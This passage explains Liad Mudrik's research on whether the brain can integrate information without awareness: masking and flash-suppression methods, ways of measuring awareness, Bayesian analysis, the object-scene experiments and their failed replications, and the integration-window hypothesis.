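# Liad Mudrik on integration without awareness and the functions of consciousness

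## Awareness, integration and how the two are tested

Liad Mudrik is a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University with doctorates in cognitive neuroscience and in philosophy. Her staff profile, *Prof. Liad Mudrik*, lists the functions of consciousness among her main research questions, specifically which processes can run without awareness and which require it. She also co-directs a program on brain, mind and consciousness at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which profiles her in *Liad Mudrik*.

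Much of Mudrik's work concerns whether the brain needs consciousness to combine separate pieces of information. *Information integration without awareness*, a 2014 review by Mudrik, Faivre and Koch, traces the idea that it does back to Descartes, Kant and William James. The review also cites modern authors who hold this view, including Bernard Baars, who wrote in 2002 that combining input from several senses requires consciousness. In 2011, Mudrik had found that people register an odd object in a scene before they are aware of the scene, which seemed to count against this view. Here, as in the review, "awareness" and "consciousness" both mean the conscious perception of a stimulus.

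### What counts as integration

In the perceptual sense, integration joins features into a single percept. A person looking at a black line has one experience of a black line, rather than separate experiences of black and of a line. In the cognitive sense, integration produces an abstract representation. A reader combines "honey" and "moon" into "honeymoon", which has a meaning that neither word has alone, or compares 2 with 4 and notices that both are even. The mathematical sense applies to systems rather than stimuli. Integrated information is the information a system has as a whole, beyond the combined information of its parts.

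Nearly everything the brain does involves some combining of information. Even to detect the tilt of a line, the visual system has to pool signals from cells that each respond to a small patch of the visual field. Mudrik and colleagues therefore limit their question to cases in which two or more distinct stimuli or features form a whole that none of them yields alone. When someone adds 2 and 3, for example, processing the two numbers separately would not bring 5 to mind. Each has to affect how the brain handles the other. Experiments therefore have to show that the brain combined two hidden stimuli, not just that it registered both.

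### Which requires which

Researchers have argued that consciousness requires integration, that integration requires consciousness, and that the two are identical. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

The claim that consciousness requires integration rests mostly on what experience is like. People do not experience a scene as a collection of unconnected parts. However, people can also be conscious of a uniform field of color or a single point of light, which seems to involve little to integrate. A direct test would be to switch off every lateral and feedback connection in someone's nervous system, so that signals could only travel forward, and see what happened to the person's experience. Nobody can do this, and Mudrik and colleagues consider the claim reasonable but say it still needs validation.

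The claim that integration requires consciousness is easier to test. It is false, at least as a claim about all integration, if people combine stimuli that they do not consciously perceive. The best-known claim of this kind comes from global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that a stimulus becomes conscious when attention amplifies the neural signal and a network of frontal and parietal areas broadcasts it across the brain. The broadcast makes the information available to many processes at once, including long-term memory, language and intentional action. Without it, information stays within the specialized system that processes it, so combining information from several such systems should require consciousness. The theory allows pooling within a single visual area to happen without consciousness, as with the tilted line.

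Integrated information theory (IIT) is the source of the identity claim. It equates a system's level of consciousness with its capacity to integrate information in the mathematical sense. If that is right, there is no consciousness without integration and no integration without consciousness. An experiment in which people combined things they denied seeing might then look like a refutation of IIT, but Mudrik and colleagues describe two ways around it:

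- The combining might run through purely feedforward connections, which according to IIT generate no experience at all. They think this unlikely, since such wiring is inefficient and untypical of the brain.
- A smaller subsystem might do the combining, next to the main one that generates the person's experience. The result would then be minimally conscious, in a part of the brain whose contents the person cannot report.

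They also note that the 2014 version of IIT made no behavioral predictions about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. Experiments with hidden stimuli therefore challenge workspace theory more than IIT.

### Unconscious and implicit processing

A person can fail to perceive a stimulus, or can perceive it without noticing how it affects them. Processing is unconscious when, for example, an experimenter hides a picture so well that the viewer sees nothing of it, but the picture still changes how fast the viewer responds to something else.

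In *How Bayesian statistics are needed to determine whether mental states are unconscious* (2015), the psychologist Zoltan Dienes describes a task in which participants repeatedly watch a stimulus appear in one of four places and press the matching button. In one such experiment, with over 1,000 trials, 90% of the trials followed a sequence that participants had not been told about, and the rest broke it. Participants responded faster when the sequence held, so they had learned something about it. If they cannot recognize the sequence afterwards, the learning is implicit, meaning that they saw every stimulus but were unaware of having connected them.

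Implicit learning is a form of integration that may well happen without people noticing, but it cannot settle the question about consciousness and integration because people consciously perceived all the things that the brain combined. Mudrik and Deouell (2022), in *Neuroscientific Evidence for Processing Without Awareness*, set it aside for this reason. They also set aside the Freudian unconscious and bodily regulation to which people have no access anyway. They focus on stimuli that people could ordinarily perceive, such as a printed word or a picture of an object, but that some manipulation keeps from awareness.

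### Two ways to hide a stimulus

Masking hides a brief stimulus by presenting other patterns just before or after it. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, a paper by 32 researchers with Mudrik as last author, illustrate it with a task about digits. A trial goes like this:

1. A pattern appears on the screen.
2. A digit, called the prime, replaces it for a very short time. Exposures of 10 or 20 milliseconds are common in this kind of research.
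3. Another pattern replaces the prime.
4. A second digit, the target, appears in full view, and the participant presses one button if it is larger than 5 and another if it is smaller.

The experimenter makes the prime more or less visible by changing the timing. Participants are slower when the prime and the target call for different buttons, as with a 2 followed by a 6, than when both call for the same button. They respond only to the target, so the delay is a sign that they processed the prime.

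A drawback of masking is that the stimulus appears only very briefly. Continuous flash suppression (CFS) can hide an image for much longer. It builds on binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different still image in each eye see the two images alternately. In 2005 Tsuchiya and Koch, in *Continuous flash suppression reduces negative afterimages*, showed a constant gray figure to one eye and, at the corresponding place in the other eye, a patchwork of colored shapes that changed every 100 milliseconds. Most people see only the flashing patches. Seventeen participants pressed a button as soon as any part of the gray figure became visible. This took 56.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.3 seconds when the patchwork didn't change. In 40 of the 272 CFS trials the figure stayed invisible for the full three minutes. Tsuchiya and Koch counted each of those trials as 180 seconds, so the true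 average was longer.

Some experimenters measure how long an image takes to become visible, a method called breaking continuous flash suppression (breaking CFS). If one kind of image becomes visible sooner than another, the difference between the two kinds may have had an effect while both were still hidden.

Mudrik and Deouell point out that almost every technique for keeping a stimulus from awareness also weakens the signal it produces in the brain, which complicates any comparison with a stimulus that people see clearly. If integration fails for the hidden stimulus, the cause may be the lack of awareness or just the weaker signal.

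### Showing processing and ruling out awareness

An experiment on unconscious processing has to show that the brain processed the stimulus and that the person did not perceive it. The slower responses in the digit task could come from participants who saw the prime, so the experimenter has to check awareness. If the prime has no effect on responses, the experimenter knows only that it was well hidden, perhaps too well for the brain to process it. Stronger masking makes participants less likely to see the prime, but it also makes an effect on their responses less likely.

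One of the two ways researchers check awareness is a subjective measure, in which participants report what they saw. Many laboratories use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four steps: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear one. Any such scale is limited because people differ in how much they need to see before they will say that they saw something. Two participants may have the same faint impression, but the more cautious one reports nothing while the other reports a glimpse. Researchers may then mistake conscious processing for unconscious processing when participants are too cautious, or exclude trials that were in fact unconscious when participants are too ready to report seeing something. Even "a brief glimpse" is ambiguous, since one participant may mean "I vaguely saw the digit" and another "something flashed and I have no idea what". A majority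 of the 32 researchers thought it safer not to count such trials as unaware, but a minority objected that people who could not make out the relevant feature were unaware of what mattered.

An objective measure tests how well people do when they must choose an answer about the stimulus: was the prime larger or smaller than 5? If they do no better than chance, researchers take them to be unaware of it. Answers are right or wrong, so a participant's reluctance to claim a glimpse matters much less. But objective measures go wrong in both directions too. They overestimate awareness if someone who saw nothing guesses well because unconscious processing steers the guess. They underestimate it in several situations that Stockart and colleagues describe:

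- The question may be harder than it should be. Participants who saw parts of a scene may be unable to tell whether it contained an odd object, and so count as unaware of a scene that they partly saw.
- Participants may be tired or bored by the time the test comes, if it comes at the end.
- A visible target can crowd out the memory of the prime. Someone who faintly saw a 2 and then clearly saw a 6 may answer "larger".
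- The test may be too short to detect a modest ability. In 12 studies that one group reanalyzed, the objective test had 82 trials on average, and the measure of processing had 335.

Researchers can introduce a further error when they drop the participants who scored above chance on an awareness test and analyze the rest. Because scores depend partly on luck, some of the remaining participants saw the stimulus but scored low, and their conscious perception can produce an effect that looks unconscious. Dropping single trials based on participants' reports carries the same risk.

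The choice of awareness measure can change the result. Mudrik and Deouell discuss a 2021 experiment in which Timo Stein and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while showing them masked faces and houses. Reducing people's guesses to chance required stronger masking than making them deny seeing anything. Visual areas responded differently to faces and houses in both conditions, but less robustly and less widely when guessing was at chance. Mudrik and Deouell suggest that the activity in that stricter condition may have reflected the shapes of the pictures rather than their meaning.

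Stockart and colleagues recommend using both measures, on every trial where possible. Even then, when people say they saw nothing but guess above chance, either they were too cautious in their reports or unconscious processing guided their guesses, and Stockart and colleagues concede that there is currently no definitive way to tell which. Evidence for unconscious integration is therefore most convincing when participants both report seeing nothing and guess at chance. In his reply, *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, the philosopher Ian Phillips welcomes most of the recommendations but expects the disagreement to outlast them because it is about theory.

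### Evidence for no effect and lack of evidence

An ordinary significance test cannot support the claim that people guess at chance, meaning that they cannot tell the stimuli apart, or the claim that a hidden scene has no effect on behavior. Both are claims that something is absent, and a non-significant result may mean either that there is no effect or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one.

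A Bayes factor separates these possibilities. It is a ratio, the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none. By a common convention a value above 3 is substantial evidence for an effect and a value below 1/3 is substantial evidence against one. Anything in between leaves the matter open. (Some researchers turn the ratio upside down, so that large values favor no effect.)

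Dienes gives an imaginary example in which people who report no experience try to tell which face flashed on a screen. Their ability is measured as d′, which is zero for pure guessing, and earlier work suggests that it should be no higher than 0.4. With 30 participants, the average d′ is 0.2 and the p-value, the usual measure of significance, is 0.4. The Bayes factor is 1.24, so the data don't settle whether people can tell the faces apart. With 300 participants, the average is 0.03 and the p-value is again 0.4, but the Bayes factor is 0.25, which means the data are four times as probable if people cannot tell the faces apart as if they can.

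The answer depends on how large an effect the researcher expects, and vague expectations make it too easy to find evidence for no effect. Dienes shows this with the learned sequence. Suppose participants recognize 52% of its fragments, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, where chance is 50%. If they could consciously use everything their response times show they learned, they might score up to 71%. With that range as the expected effect, the Bayes factor is 0.48, which is inconclusive. With a default setting that allows for almost any size of effect, it is 0.13, and the same data would count as substantial evidence that the knowledge was unconscious.

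## The object-scene experiments and the attempts to repeat them

People are slower and less accurate at taking in a scene when it contains something that doesn't belong, such as a polar bear in a concert hall. Neither the bear nor the hall is odd by itself, so if the mismatch affects someone's behavior, their brain must have identified both, at least roughly, and combined them.

In *Processing Visual Context Violations*, a summary of her doctoral research, Mudrik explains why she thought this might happen without awareness. She had used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, while people looked at ordinary and odd scenes in full view. The two kinds of scene produced different activity from about 270 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and from about 240 in a second experiment. Mudrik concluded that context influences how people identify an object,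 not just how they interpret it afterwards. She reasoned that a process that starts so early might not need awareness.

### Pictures that differ only in meaning

Mudrik made 188 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows a person doing something with an object that fits the scene in one version and one that doesn't in the other. For example, a woman puts food or a chessboard in an oven, or two athletes play basketball with a ball or a watermelon. After a pretest with 24 people, Mudrik dropped 27 pairs, leaving 161. Faivre, Dubois and colleagues (2019) explain in *Imaging object-scene relations processing in visible and invisible natural scenes* that the object was pasted into both versions of each scene, so traces of editing could not reveal which version was the odd one.

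*Breaking continuous flash suppression*, a review of 30 studies by Gayet, Van der Stigchel and Paffen (2014), reports that pictures with higher contrast or finer detail break through CFS more readily. If the odd pictures had more contrast on average, they would become visible sooner whatever they depicted. Mudrik therefore matched or checked the pictures for contrast, brightness, color and fineness of detail. She also compared the fitting and the odd pictures with two image-analysis algorithms and found no systematic differences.

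### The 2011 experiment

Mudrik, Breska and colleagues (2011), in *Integration Without Awareness*, hid scenes of this kind with CFS and measured how long they took to become visible. The experiment had 18 participants, according to a news release from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychologists Discover We’ve Been Underestimating the Unconscious Mind*. A trial went like this:

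1. Patterns of colored blocks flashed in the participant's dominant eye ten times a second. The other eye received a scene, on the left or the right.
2. The contrast of the scene rose from 0 to 100% during the first second.
3. Over the next 5.1 seconds the contrast of the flashing patterns fell by 2% every 100 milliseconds, which made the scene easier and easier to see.
4. The participant pressed one of two buttons, for left or right, as soon as they detected the scene.

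Participants detected scenes with an odd object significantly sooner than scenes with a fitting one. This is a congruency effect, meaning that the response depends on whether the object fits the scene.

Participants might have glimpsed parts of the scene before they pressed the button and reacted faster to the odd parts, in which case the effect would not be unconscious. The researchers tested this with a control condition without suppression. They blended the same scenes into the flashing patterns, showed the result to both eyes and raised the contrast of the scene by 2.5% every 100 milliseconds. The scene again emerged gradually, so participants should have had similar glimpses of it. They detected odd and fitting scenes equally fast, and the researchers concluded that the effect under CFS arose while the scenes were still hidden.

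Mudrik proposed that the brain combines object and scene unconsciously, and that consciousness becomes involved when the combination makes no sense. A chessboard in an oven needs working out, so it reaches awareness sooner. On this view, people need consciousness to deal with novelty rather than to integrate information. The conclusion holds only if the two sets of pictures differ solely in how well the object fits the scene, the time difference is real, and that difference arises before the scene starts to come into view. Critics have questioned all three assumptions.

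Mudrik also used the pictures in an experiment on ordinary binocular rivalry. She showed a scene with a fitting object to one eye and the same scene with an odd object to the other, and participants saw the odd object for more of the time. The difference disappeared when she removed the background and let the two objects compete alone, so it came from the relation between object and scene. Participants were slower to disengage from an odd object once they had noticed it, but the odd objects did not attract attention any better than the fitting ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the pictures work as designed, but it does little to support unconscious integration.

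### What breakthrough times measure

Some pictures are easier to detect than others, with or without suppression. A control condition without suppression is meant to reveal such differences. The reasoning is that if odd scenes have an advantage under CFS but not in the control condition, the advantage must come from unconscious processing.

Stein, Hebart and Sterzer (2011), in *Breaking Continuous Flash Suppression*, tested this reasoning in six experiments with upright and upside-down faces. Participants detected upright faces faster under CFS. They also did so in the control conditions, but by a smaller margin. Response times were distributed differently in the two conditions, and when Stein and colleagues matched the distributions, the advantage of upright faces was about the same in both. The larger advantage under CFS therefore need not reflect unconscious processing. Participants' ratings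 also indicated that the control conditions did not look like CFS to them.

People usually respond much faster in a control condition, which according to Gayet and colleagues also shrinks any difference in response time between two kinds of picture, so a real difference can go undetected. The odd scenes in Mudrik's experiment may therefore have been slightly easier to detect all along, and the control condition too insensitive to reveal it. Stein and colleagues worked with faces, so they did not show that this happened with the scenes, but their results mean the control condition cannot rule it out.

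Gayet and colleagues argued that crude visual features are enough to explain most results with this method. Fearful faces, for example, break through sooner than neutral ones even when they are upside down and their meaning is harder to extract, so the advantage may not be due to emotion. Upright faces break through sooner than inverted ones, but the same is true of three blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth.

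Turning the pictures upside down tests whether an effect comes from their meaning, because it makes them harder to understand without changing their contrast, colors or level of detail. An effect of meaning should shrink or disappear, so one that survives probably comes from some visual difference between the pictures. This test can reveal the influence of differences that nobody thought to measure, whereas the image-analysis algorithms that Mudrik ran could find only the kinds they were designed to detect.

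Gayet and colleagues accepted that the scenes from 2011 seem too complex for the explanations that work for faces, and that the result looks like an effect of meaning. But they objected that the experiment had no upside-down condition. Eight of the 30 studies they reviewed had looked for effects of meaning. Four of these turned out to have a simpler visual explanation, and three, including the 2011 experiment, lacked the controls to exclude one. They were convinced only by a study of Chinese words, in which neutral words broke through sooner than emotional ones, but only when the words were upright and unscrambled and the flashing patterns were in the other eye.

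Gayet and colleagues also found the direction of the scene effect puzzling. Familiar things, such as the faces of people one knows or words in an alphabet one can read, usually break through sooner, but in the 2011 experiment the unfamiliar scenes did. A 2012 study by Asael Sklar and colleagues had found the same with phrases, with "she ironed coffee" breaking through sooner than "she drank coffee". Gayet and colleagues thought complexity could conceivably change the size of a familiarity effect, but did not expect it to reverse the effect.

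Breakthrough times are also hard to interpret because pictures do not come into view all at once. Under CFS, people can become aware of some features of a picture while others stay hidden, so the difference in button-press times between odd and fitting scenes may have arisen when participants were already partly aware of the scene. Gayet and colleagues therefore recommend treating breakthrough times as a measure of how readily things reach awareness, not of what the brain does with things that stay out of it.

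In 2024, *A new 'CFS tracking' paradigm reveals uniform suppression depth* introduced a way to measure how strongly the flashing patterns suppress a picture. The picture's contrast falls until the participant reports that the picture has disappeared, then rises until the participant sees it again, and the cycle repeats. The depth of suppression is the difference between the contrast at which the picture breaks through and the lower contrast at which it vanishes.

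In one experiment 18 people did this with faces, familiar objects, stripes, patterns of rings or rays, and scrambled images. Scrambled images needed almost twice as much contrast as faces to break through, as earlier studies would suggest. But for every kind of picture, the contrast then had to fall to a little under a fifth of the breakthrough level before it vanished. The data were about 20 times as probable if suppression was equally deep for all five kinds as if its depth varied.

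If unconscious processing had helped the hidden faces break through, they should also have been harder to suppress again. Instead, people could see faces at lower contrasts than scrambled images both when the pictures were appearing and when they were disappearing, which suggests that faces are just easier to see. The researchers did not compare odd scenes with fitting ones, so odd scenes could still be an exception. But faster breakthrough alone no longer shows that the brain did something special with a picture while it was hidden.

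### Repeating the breakthrough experiment

Moors, Boelens and colleagues (2016), in *Scene Integration Without Awareness*, tested whether the 2011 effect could be reproduced. They compared odd and fitting scenes under CFS in three experiments, included the upside-down scenes that the original study lacked, and analyzed the results with Bayesian statistics.

Moors and colleagues found no convincing evidence that odd scenes broke through sooner, or that turning the scenes upside down made a difference. The upside-down scenes were meant to show whether the effect came from meaning or from some visual difference, but there was no clear effect to explain. They reported "no conclusive evidence" for processing of scene congruency under CFS, which is a more cautious claim than saying they had evidence against it.

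Mudrik has since treated the 2011 finding as one that failed to replicate. In their 2019 paper, Faivre and colleagues, with Mudrik as last author, give this failure as one reason to think that such integration may be impossible without awareness.

### Scenes that stay hidden

By 2016 there was a second congruency effect, which did not depend on breakthrough times. Mudrik and Koch (2013), in *Differential processing of invisible congruent and incongruent scenes*, used masking to hide scenes with a fitting or an odd object. In one example, a man fills a mug with coffee, and in the odd version toilet paper takes the place of the mug. The scenes had reduced contrast, and some were shown for only 33 milliseconds. After each hidden scene, another scene flashed, and participants judged as fast as they could whether its object fitted. They took longer when the hidden scene had contained an odd object.

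This design avoids having a picture gradually come into view, because the masked scene is gone before the participant responds. But it depends on participants not having seen the scene, which Mudrik and Koch checked with both subjective and objective measures. They left open whether participants had related the odd object to the whole scene or only to another object in it, such as the toilet paper to a coffee pot, and either would count as integration.

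In *Evidence for Implicit—But Not Unconscious—Processing of Object-Scene Relations*, Biderman and Mudrik (2018) tried to reproduce the slower responses and could not. Their Bayesian analysis gave evidence against unconscious integration of objects and scenes, and they concluded that there was at that point no compelling evidence that people process the fit between object and scene without awareness. This result is stronger than that of Moors and colleagues, who reported only a lack of convincing evidence for an effect. Mudrik was also one of the two researchers who had made the original claim.

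Biderman and Mudrik did find a congruency effect when participants consciously saw the scenes briefly. Scenes with an odd object took longer to process, even when participants noticed nothing odd. This processing was implicit rather than unconscious, because participants saw the scenes.

The finding suggests a possible explanation for the earlier result. If some participants in 2013 glimpsed the masked scenes without noticing what was wrong with them, they could have responded more slowly and still done badly when asked whether the object fitted. Their conscious but implicit processing would then have looked unconscious. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the original effect may have been due to chance.

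### Looking for integration in the brain

Slower button presses are an indirect sign of integration, and an effect in the brain might be too small to change how fast people respond. Faivre and colleagues therefore looked for a difference in brain activity between odd and fitting scenes. They scanned 18 students at the California Institute of Technology using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity.

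On each trial a scene appeared three times for 33 milliseconds, with masks before and after it. The gap between scene and mask was 17 milliseconds in the invisible condition and between 50 and 200 in the visible condition. The contrast of the scenes and masks did not change between conditions, so the unseen scenes were no fainter than the seen ones, although masks that follow so closely can still disrupt the brain's response. Participants only had to rate how well they saw each scene. They did not have to make a decision about the odd object, which previous researchers had suspected was the source of some brain activity in such experiments.

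The analysis of the invisible condition covered only trials on which participants reported seeing nothing or having a vague perception of something. In separate tests they also had to guess two things about hidden scenes:

| What participants guessed | Correct answers (chance is 50%) | Bayes factor for better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the object fitted | 51.6% | 0.49 |
| Whether the scene was upright or upside down | 56.0% | 3.3 |

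The first result is inconclusive, since the data were only twice as probable if participants could not tell odd scenes from fitting ones as they were if participants could. The second is evidence that some participants could tell which way up the scenes were, so the scenes were not completely hidden. Faivre and colleagues therefore called the processing they were looking for unconscious only with respect to whether the object fitted the scene, and accepted that participants may have been partly aware of the scenes.

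When people saw the scenes, odd objects produced more activity than fitting ones in visual areas involved in recognizing objects, in the parahippocampal cortex, which responds to scenes and their associations, and in parts of the frontal lobes. The researchers also trained a program to classify the scenes as odd or fitting from patterns of brain activity, and it succeeded in 12 regions. With hidden scenes, no region was more active for one kind than for the other, and the program failed in every region.

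The data are too weak to conclude from this that the brain does not relate an object to its scene without awareness. The Bayes factors for the hidden scenes were all between 1/3 and 3, which is inconclusive. Even with visible scenes, the program was right only 54 to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If masking weakened the signal without removing it, the program could easily have missed what was left. Faivre and colleagues thought they had probably tested too few people on too few trials.

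fMRI may also be a poor tool for finding such effects. Faivre and colleagues cite an experiment in which hidden cues about a reward improved people's performance as much as visible cues did. Only the visible cues produced measurable activity in several of the brain regions involved. In their own experiment, visual areas did respond more to hidden scenes than to trials with no scene at all, so the masks had not blocked everything. The experiment cannot tell whether the brain went on to relate the object to the scene.

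Later studies from Mudrik's laboratory also provide evidence against unconscious integration. Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues (2025) used EEG and reached the conclusion in their title, *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*. Mudrik Lab's *Publications* lists two papers from 2024 with similar results. In one, Tal and Mudrik repeated an earlier study and found no evidence that people unconsciously start and follow arithmetic rules. In the other, Tal and colleagues found that context affects how people recognize ambiguous objects only with awareness.

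These results are averages, and an average near zero could conceal real effects if a hidden stimulus slowed some people and sped up others. Yaron, Faivre, Mudrik and Mazor examined this possibility in 2025 and concluded that individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing.

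## What consciousness may add to integration

When Mudrik, Faivre and Koch wrote their 2014 review, nobody had yet published a failed replication of the experiments with hidden scenes. Many studies seemed to show that people combine things they do not perceive, which raised the question of what consciousness adds. Mudrik and colleagues answered that unconscious integration exists but is limited, and that the more complex or unfamiliar the material, the more likely people are to need consciousness to combine it.

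They describe these limits in terms of integration windows. An integration window is the greatest distance across which the brain can still combine two things, and they measure distance in four ways:

- **Space:** how far apart the two things are.
- **Time:** how long the interval between them is.
- **Senses:** how many senses are involved. A written word and a spoken one involve two.
- **Meaning:** how complex the relation is. Two street signs are simply related. A signpost pointing in many directions and a puzzled face are related only if one thinks of a person who doesn't know which way to go.

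The review examines four claims about what requires consciousness: integrating information over long distances in space and time, processing complex relations of meaning, combining information from several senses, and forming combinations that a person has not already learned. The last claim concerns a person's previous experience with the material rather than the size of the window over which information is integrated.

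### Distance in space and time

To test whether the spatial window shrinks without awareness, Mudrik and colleagues proposed an experiment with four tilted bars. Three lean 45 degrees one way, and the fourth, which is one of the two in the middle, leans 45 degrees the other way. People take in the average of such a group at a glance, and the average leaves an aftereffect, a bias in how they see what comes next. The aftereffect should therefore reveal which bars the brain averaged:

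- The two central bars average (45 − 45) / 2 = 0 degrees, which is upright.
- All four bars average (45 + 45 + 45 − 45) / 4 = 22.5 degrees.

Visible bars should leave the aftereffect of a 22.5-degree tilt. If hidden bars did the same, the window would include all four bars even without awareness. If hidden bars acted like an upright bar, the window would have shrunk to the central pair, as Mudrik and colleagues expected. But that result would be hard to interpret, because neither an upright average nor bars that the brain never processed should leave a tilt aftereffect. Mudrik and colleagues also proposed a version with shapes of different sizes, which avoids this problem because the average size is never zero.

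On integration over time, the review could draw on finished experiments. In one, people followed a hidden instruction to add two hidden numbers shown 180 milliseconds apart. In another, they learned hidden sequences of up to three symbols, spread over about half a second. The most surprising result was that people associated hidden words across intervals of 6 to 78 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with a short window for integration. However, people could not carry out two hidden steps in a row, adding two numbers and then comparing the sum with 5. The most direct test varied the timing of visible and hidden moving figures, and the window was shorter when people were unaware of the motion.

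In *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* (2021), Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues, including Faivre and Mudrik, reviewed the studies published since 2013. They took each study's conclusions at face value, so the review doesn't assess how reliable those conclusions are. Studies generally found unconscious integration across less than 3 degrees of the visual field, where one degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Beyond 4 degrees the results conflicted. Few studies compared different distances, and those that did found integration at every distance they tried or at none, perhaps because the distances were so similar. A later experiment by Van Opstal and Rooyakkers (2022) fits the hypothesis better, because people combined hidden letters only when the letters were close together.

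The claim about long distances has gained a little support in space but almost none in time. One EEG study found signs that people combined hidden words over short intervals but not long ones, though the longer intervals also contained more words. Two other studies reported integration over 1.3 and 3.3 seconds. At an interval of 96 milliseconds, people combined the directions of two hidden arrows but not the meanings of two hidden words. Hirschhorn and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the material may matter more than the time between its parts.

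### Complex meanings

By 2014, experiments had suggested that people could unconsciously judge whether hidden letters were alike, understand a hidden "not", and average up to five hidden numbers. A 2012 study by Sklar and colleagues suggested that people could also read hidden phrases and subtract hidden numbers. Mudrik and colleagues concluded that some complex integration might occur without awareness, but that the experiments differed too much to show its limits.

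Much of this evidence has since weakened. In 2018 Rabagliati, Robertson and Carmel could not replicate the reading result, either with sentences of four or five words or with two-word phrases. Their replication did not settle whether people can subtract hidden numbers, but in 2024 Tal and Mudrik failed to find that people unconsciously follow arithmetic rules, which gives a reason to doubt unconscious subtraction too.

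Evidence for shorter combinations has held up better. Mudrik and Deouell describe a 2014 EEG study that measured the N400, a brain response that grows when a word is hard to interpret. A hidden pair such as "not bad" changed the N400 to a following word such as "murder", which suggests that people had combined the pair. In a 2019 study, however, a short sentence affected the N400 to a following picture only when people could see it, while single words had an effect even when hidden. Mudrik and Deouell conclude that there is little evidence that people unconsciously combine more than two words, or combine objects with scenes.

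Biderman, Shir and Mudrik (2020), in *B or 13?*, compared simple and complex relations more directly. They used a sign that people can read as the letter B or the number 13, depending on the gap between its two parts. They placed it between an A and a C or between a 12 and a 14. The sign was always visible, but masks hid its neighbors. In the first experiment, the hidden neighbors had a weak effect, which reversed for the widest gap. In the second, with 24 new participants and an analysis plan fixed in advance, people were reliably more likely to read the sign as 13 between hidden numbers than between hidden letters.

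The researchers then replaced numbers and letters with words. The experiments were in Hebrew, but an English equivalent would be a sign halfway between A and H. Between C and T it should look like an A, because "cat" is a word and "cht" is not, and between T and E it should look like an H. The neighboring letters had this effect only when they were visible. Two control experiments with 34 people each ruled out several differences in procedure as the explanation. In a final experiment, 34 people did both tasks, and again only the number-or-letter context had an effect without awareness.

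The claim about meaning predicts this pattern, but the positive result is weak evidence for integration. A hidden 12 may make people readier to report a number without the brain relating it to the sign. Biderman and colleagues allow for this by describing the effect as requiring "simple integration or none at all". The sign was also visible, so participants did not have to combine two hidden stimuli.

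Tal, Sar-Shalom and colleagues (2024), in *Awareness is needed for contextual effects in ambiguous object recognition*, did a similar test with pictures. They blurred objects until two different ones looked alike, such as a fish and a leaf, and showed them with a scene that suited one of the two, such as a coral reef or a tree. Participants chose between the two names. In the three experiments the scene appeared together with the object, before it, or 130 milliseconds after it:

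| When the scene appeared | Choices that fit a visible scene | Choices that fit a hidden scene |
|---|---|---|
| With the object | 66.7% | 50.5% |
| Before the object | 76.9% | 51.0% |
| After the object | 58.3% | 50.2% |

Chance is 50%, so the hidden scenes had no measurable effect, even when the researchers pooled all 101 people in the hidden conditions. In a separate test, these people could tell a hidden scene from a scrambled image slightly better than chance, although they reported seeing nothing. They therefore processed some information about the scenes, but not enough to influence the choice. Tal and colleagues point out that the brain may be unable to process a hidden scene well enough to use it, in which case the failure occurs before any integration.

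The 2025 EEG study by Palgi and colleagues removed the scenes and used only pairs of objects, either related, such as a camera and a tripod, or unrelated, such as fireworks and chewing gum. When people saw the pairs, the relation affected both their response speed and the N400. When people did not see them, neither effect appeared, and a program trained on the EEG could not distinguish the two kinds of pair. In the larger of the two EEG experiments with hidden pairs, which had 45 participants, the data were about 12 times as probable if the relation had no effect on the N400 as if it had one. But the brain may have failed to identify the objects or to process two of them at once, and either failure would have prevented it from relating them.

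Of the four claims, the one about meaning has gained the most support, mainly because the best-known evidence against it did not hold up. The claim is still loosely defined, because nobody has a scale for the complexity of a relation, and Mudrik and colleagues say that no clear line separates high-level from low-level processing. Reviewers who already know the results may therefore call a relation complex because people failed to process it without awareness.

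### Several senses

Signals from the eyes and ears first reach different parts of the brain, so the widespread broadcast that workspace theory equates with consciousness seems well suited to combining them. Before 2014, almost every experiment on the question had hidden only one of the two stimuli. Workspace theorists can easily explain such results because, in their view, the brain broadcasts the conscious stimulus everywhere, including to the area that is processing the hidden one. In the one exception, sleepers learned to associate tones with odors, but they may have been briefly aware of both and forgotten them by morning.

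Faivre, Mudrik and colleagues (2014), in *Multisensory Integration in Complete Unawareness*, hid both stimuli from people who were awake. A written digit appeared for 30 milliseconds between masks while the same or a different digit was spoken very quietly between bursts of scrambled speech. A written and a spoken letter followed, both easy to perceive, and participants pressed one of two keys to report whether the letters matched. Before the hidden trials, they had done 96 trials in which they could see and hear the digits.

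When the letters matched, the 21 participants responded 59 milliseconds faster if the hidden digits had matched too. For the match between the digits to have this effect, the brain must have related one digit to the other. Yet participants were no better than chance at judging whether the digits matched, and afterwards reported having perceived none of them.

The effect is not very secure. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 118 milliseconds, and it did not appear when the letters differed. In another experiment, which hid only the spoken digit, there was an effect when the letters differed but none when they matched. Faivre and colleagues suggested several possible reasons but could not say which was right.

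Another objection is that this is not sensory integration. The brain could recognize a written 6 and a spoken "six" separately and then compare the two numbers, without merging sight and sound. Faivre and colleagues acknowledge that the match was "mostly defined at a semantic level", but they count judgments about meaning as multisensory integration if the information comes from different senses. Hirschhorn and colleagues later discussed the study under integration of meaning.

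Sight and sound can merge into something new. In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching lips say "ma" report hearing "na". The 2014 review describes an experiment that hid the lips with continuous flash suppression (CFS). Lip movements that didn't match the sound still slowed people's responses to a later target, but people heard the sound that was actually played.

In 2018 Scott, Samaha and colleagues reported that people had learned associations between hidden words, including between a written and a spoken one. If this result and the digit study are right, relating the meanings of stimuli from two senses does not always require consciousness. That would not refute workspace theory, which allows for cells outside the workspace that respond to more than one sense. No experiment described here shows two hidden stimuli merging into a new percept. Hirschhorn and colleagues left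 the window for senses out of their review because few people had studied it.

### Links first learned consciously

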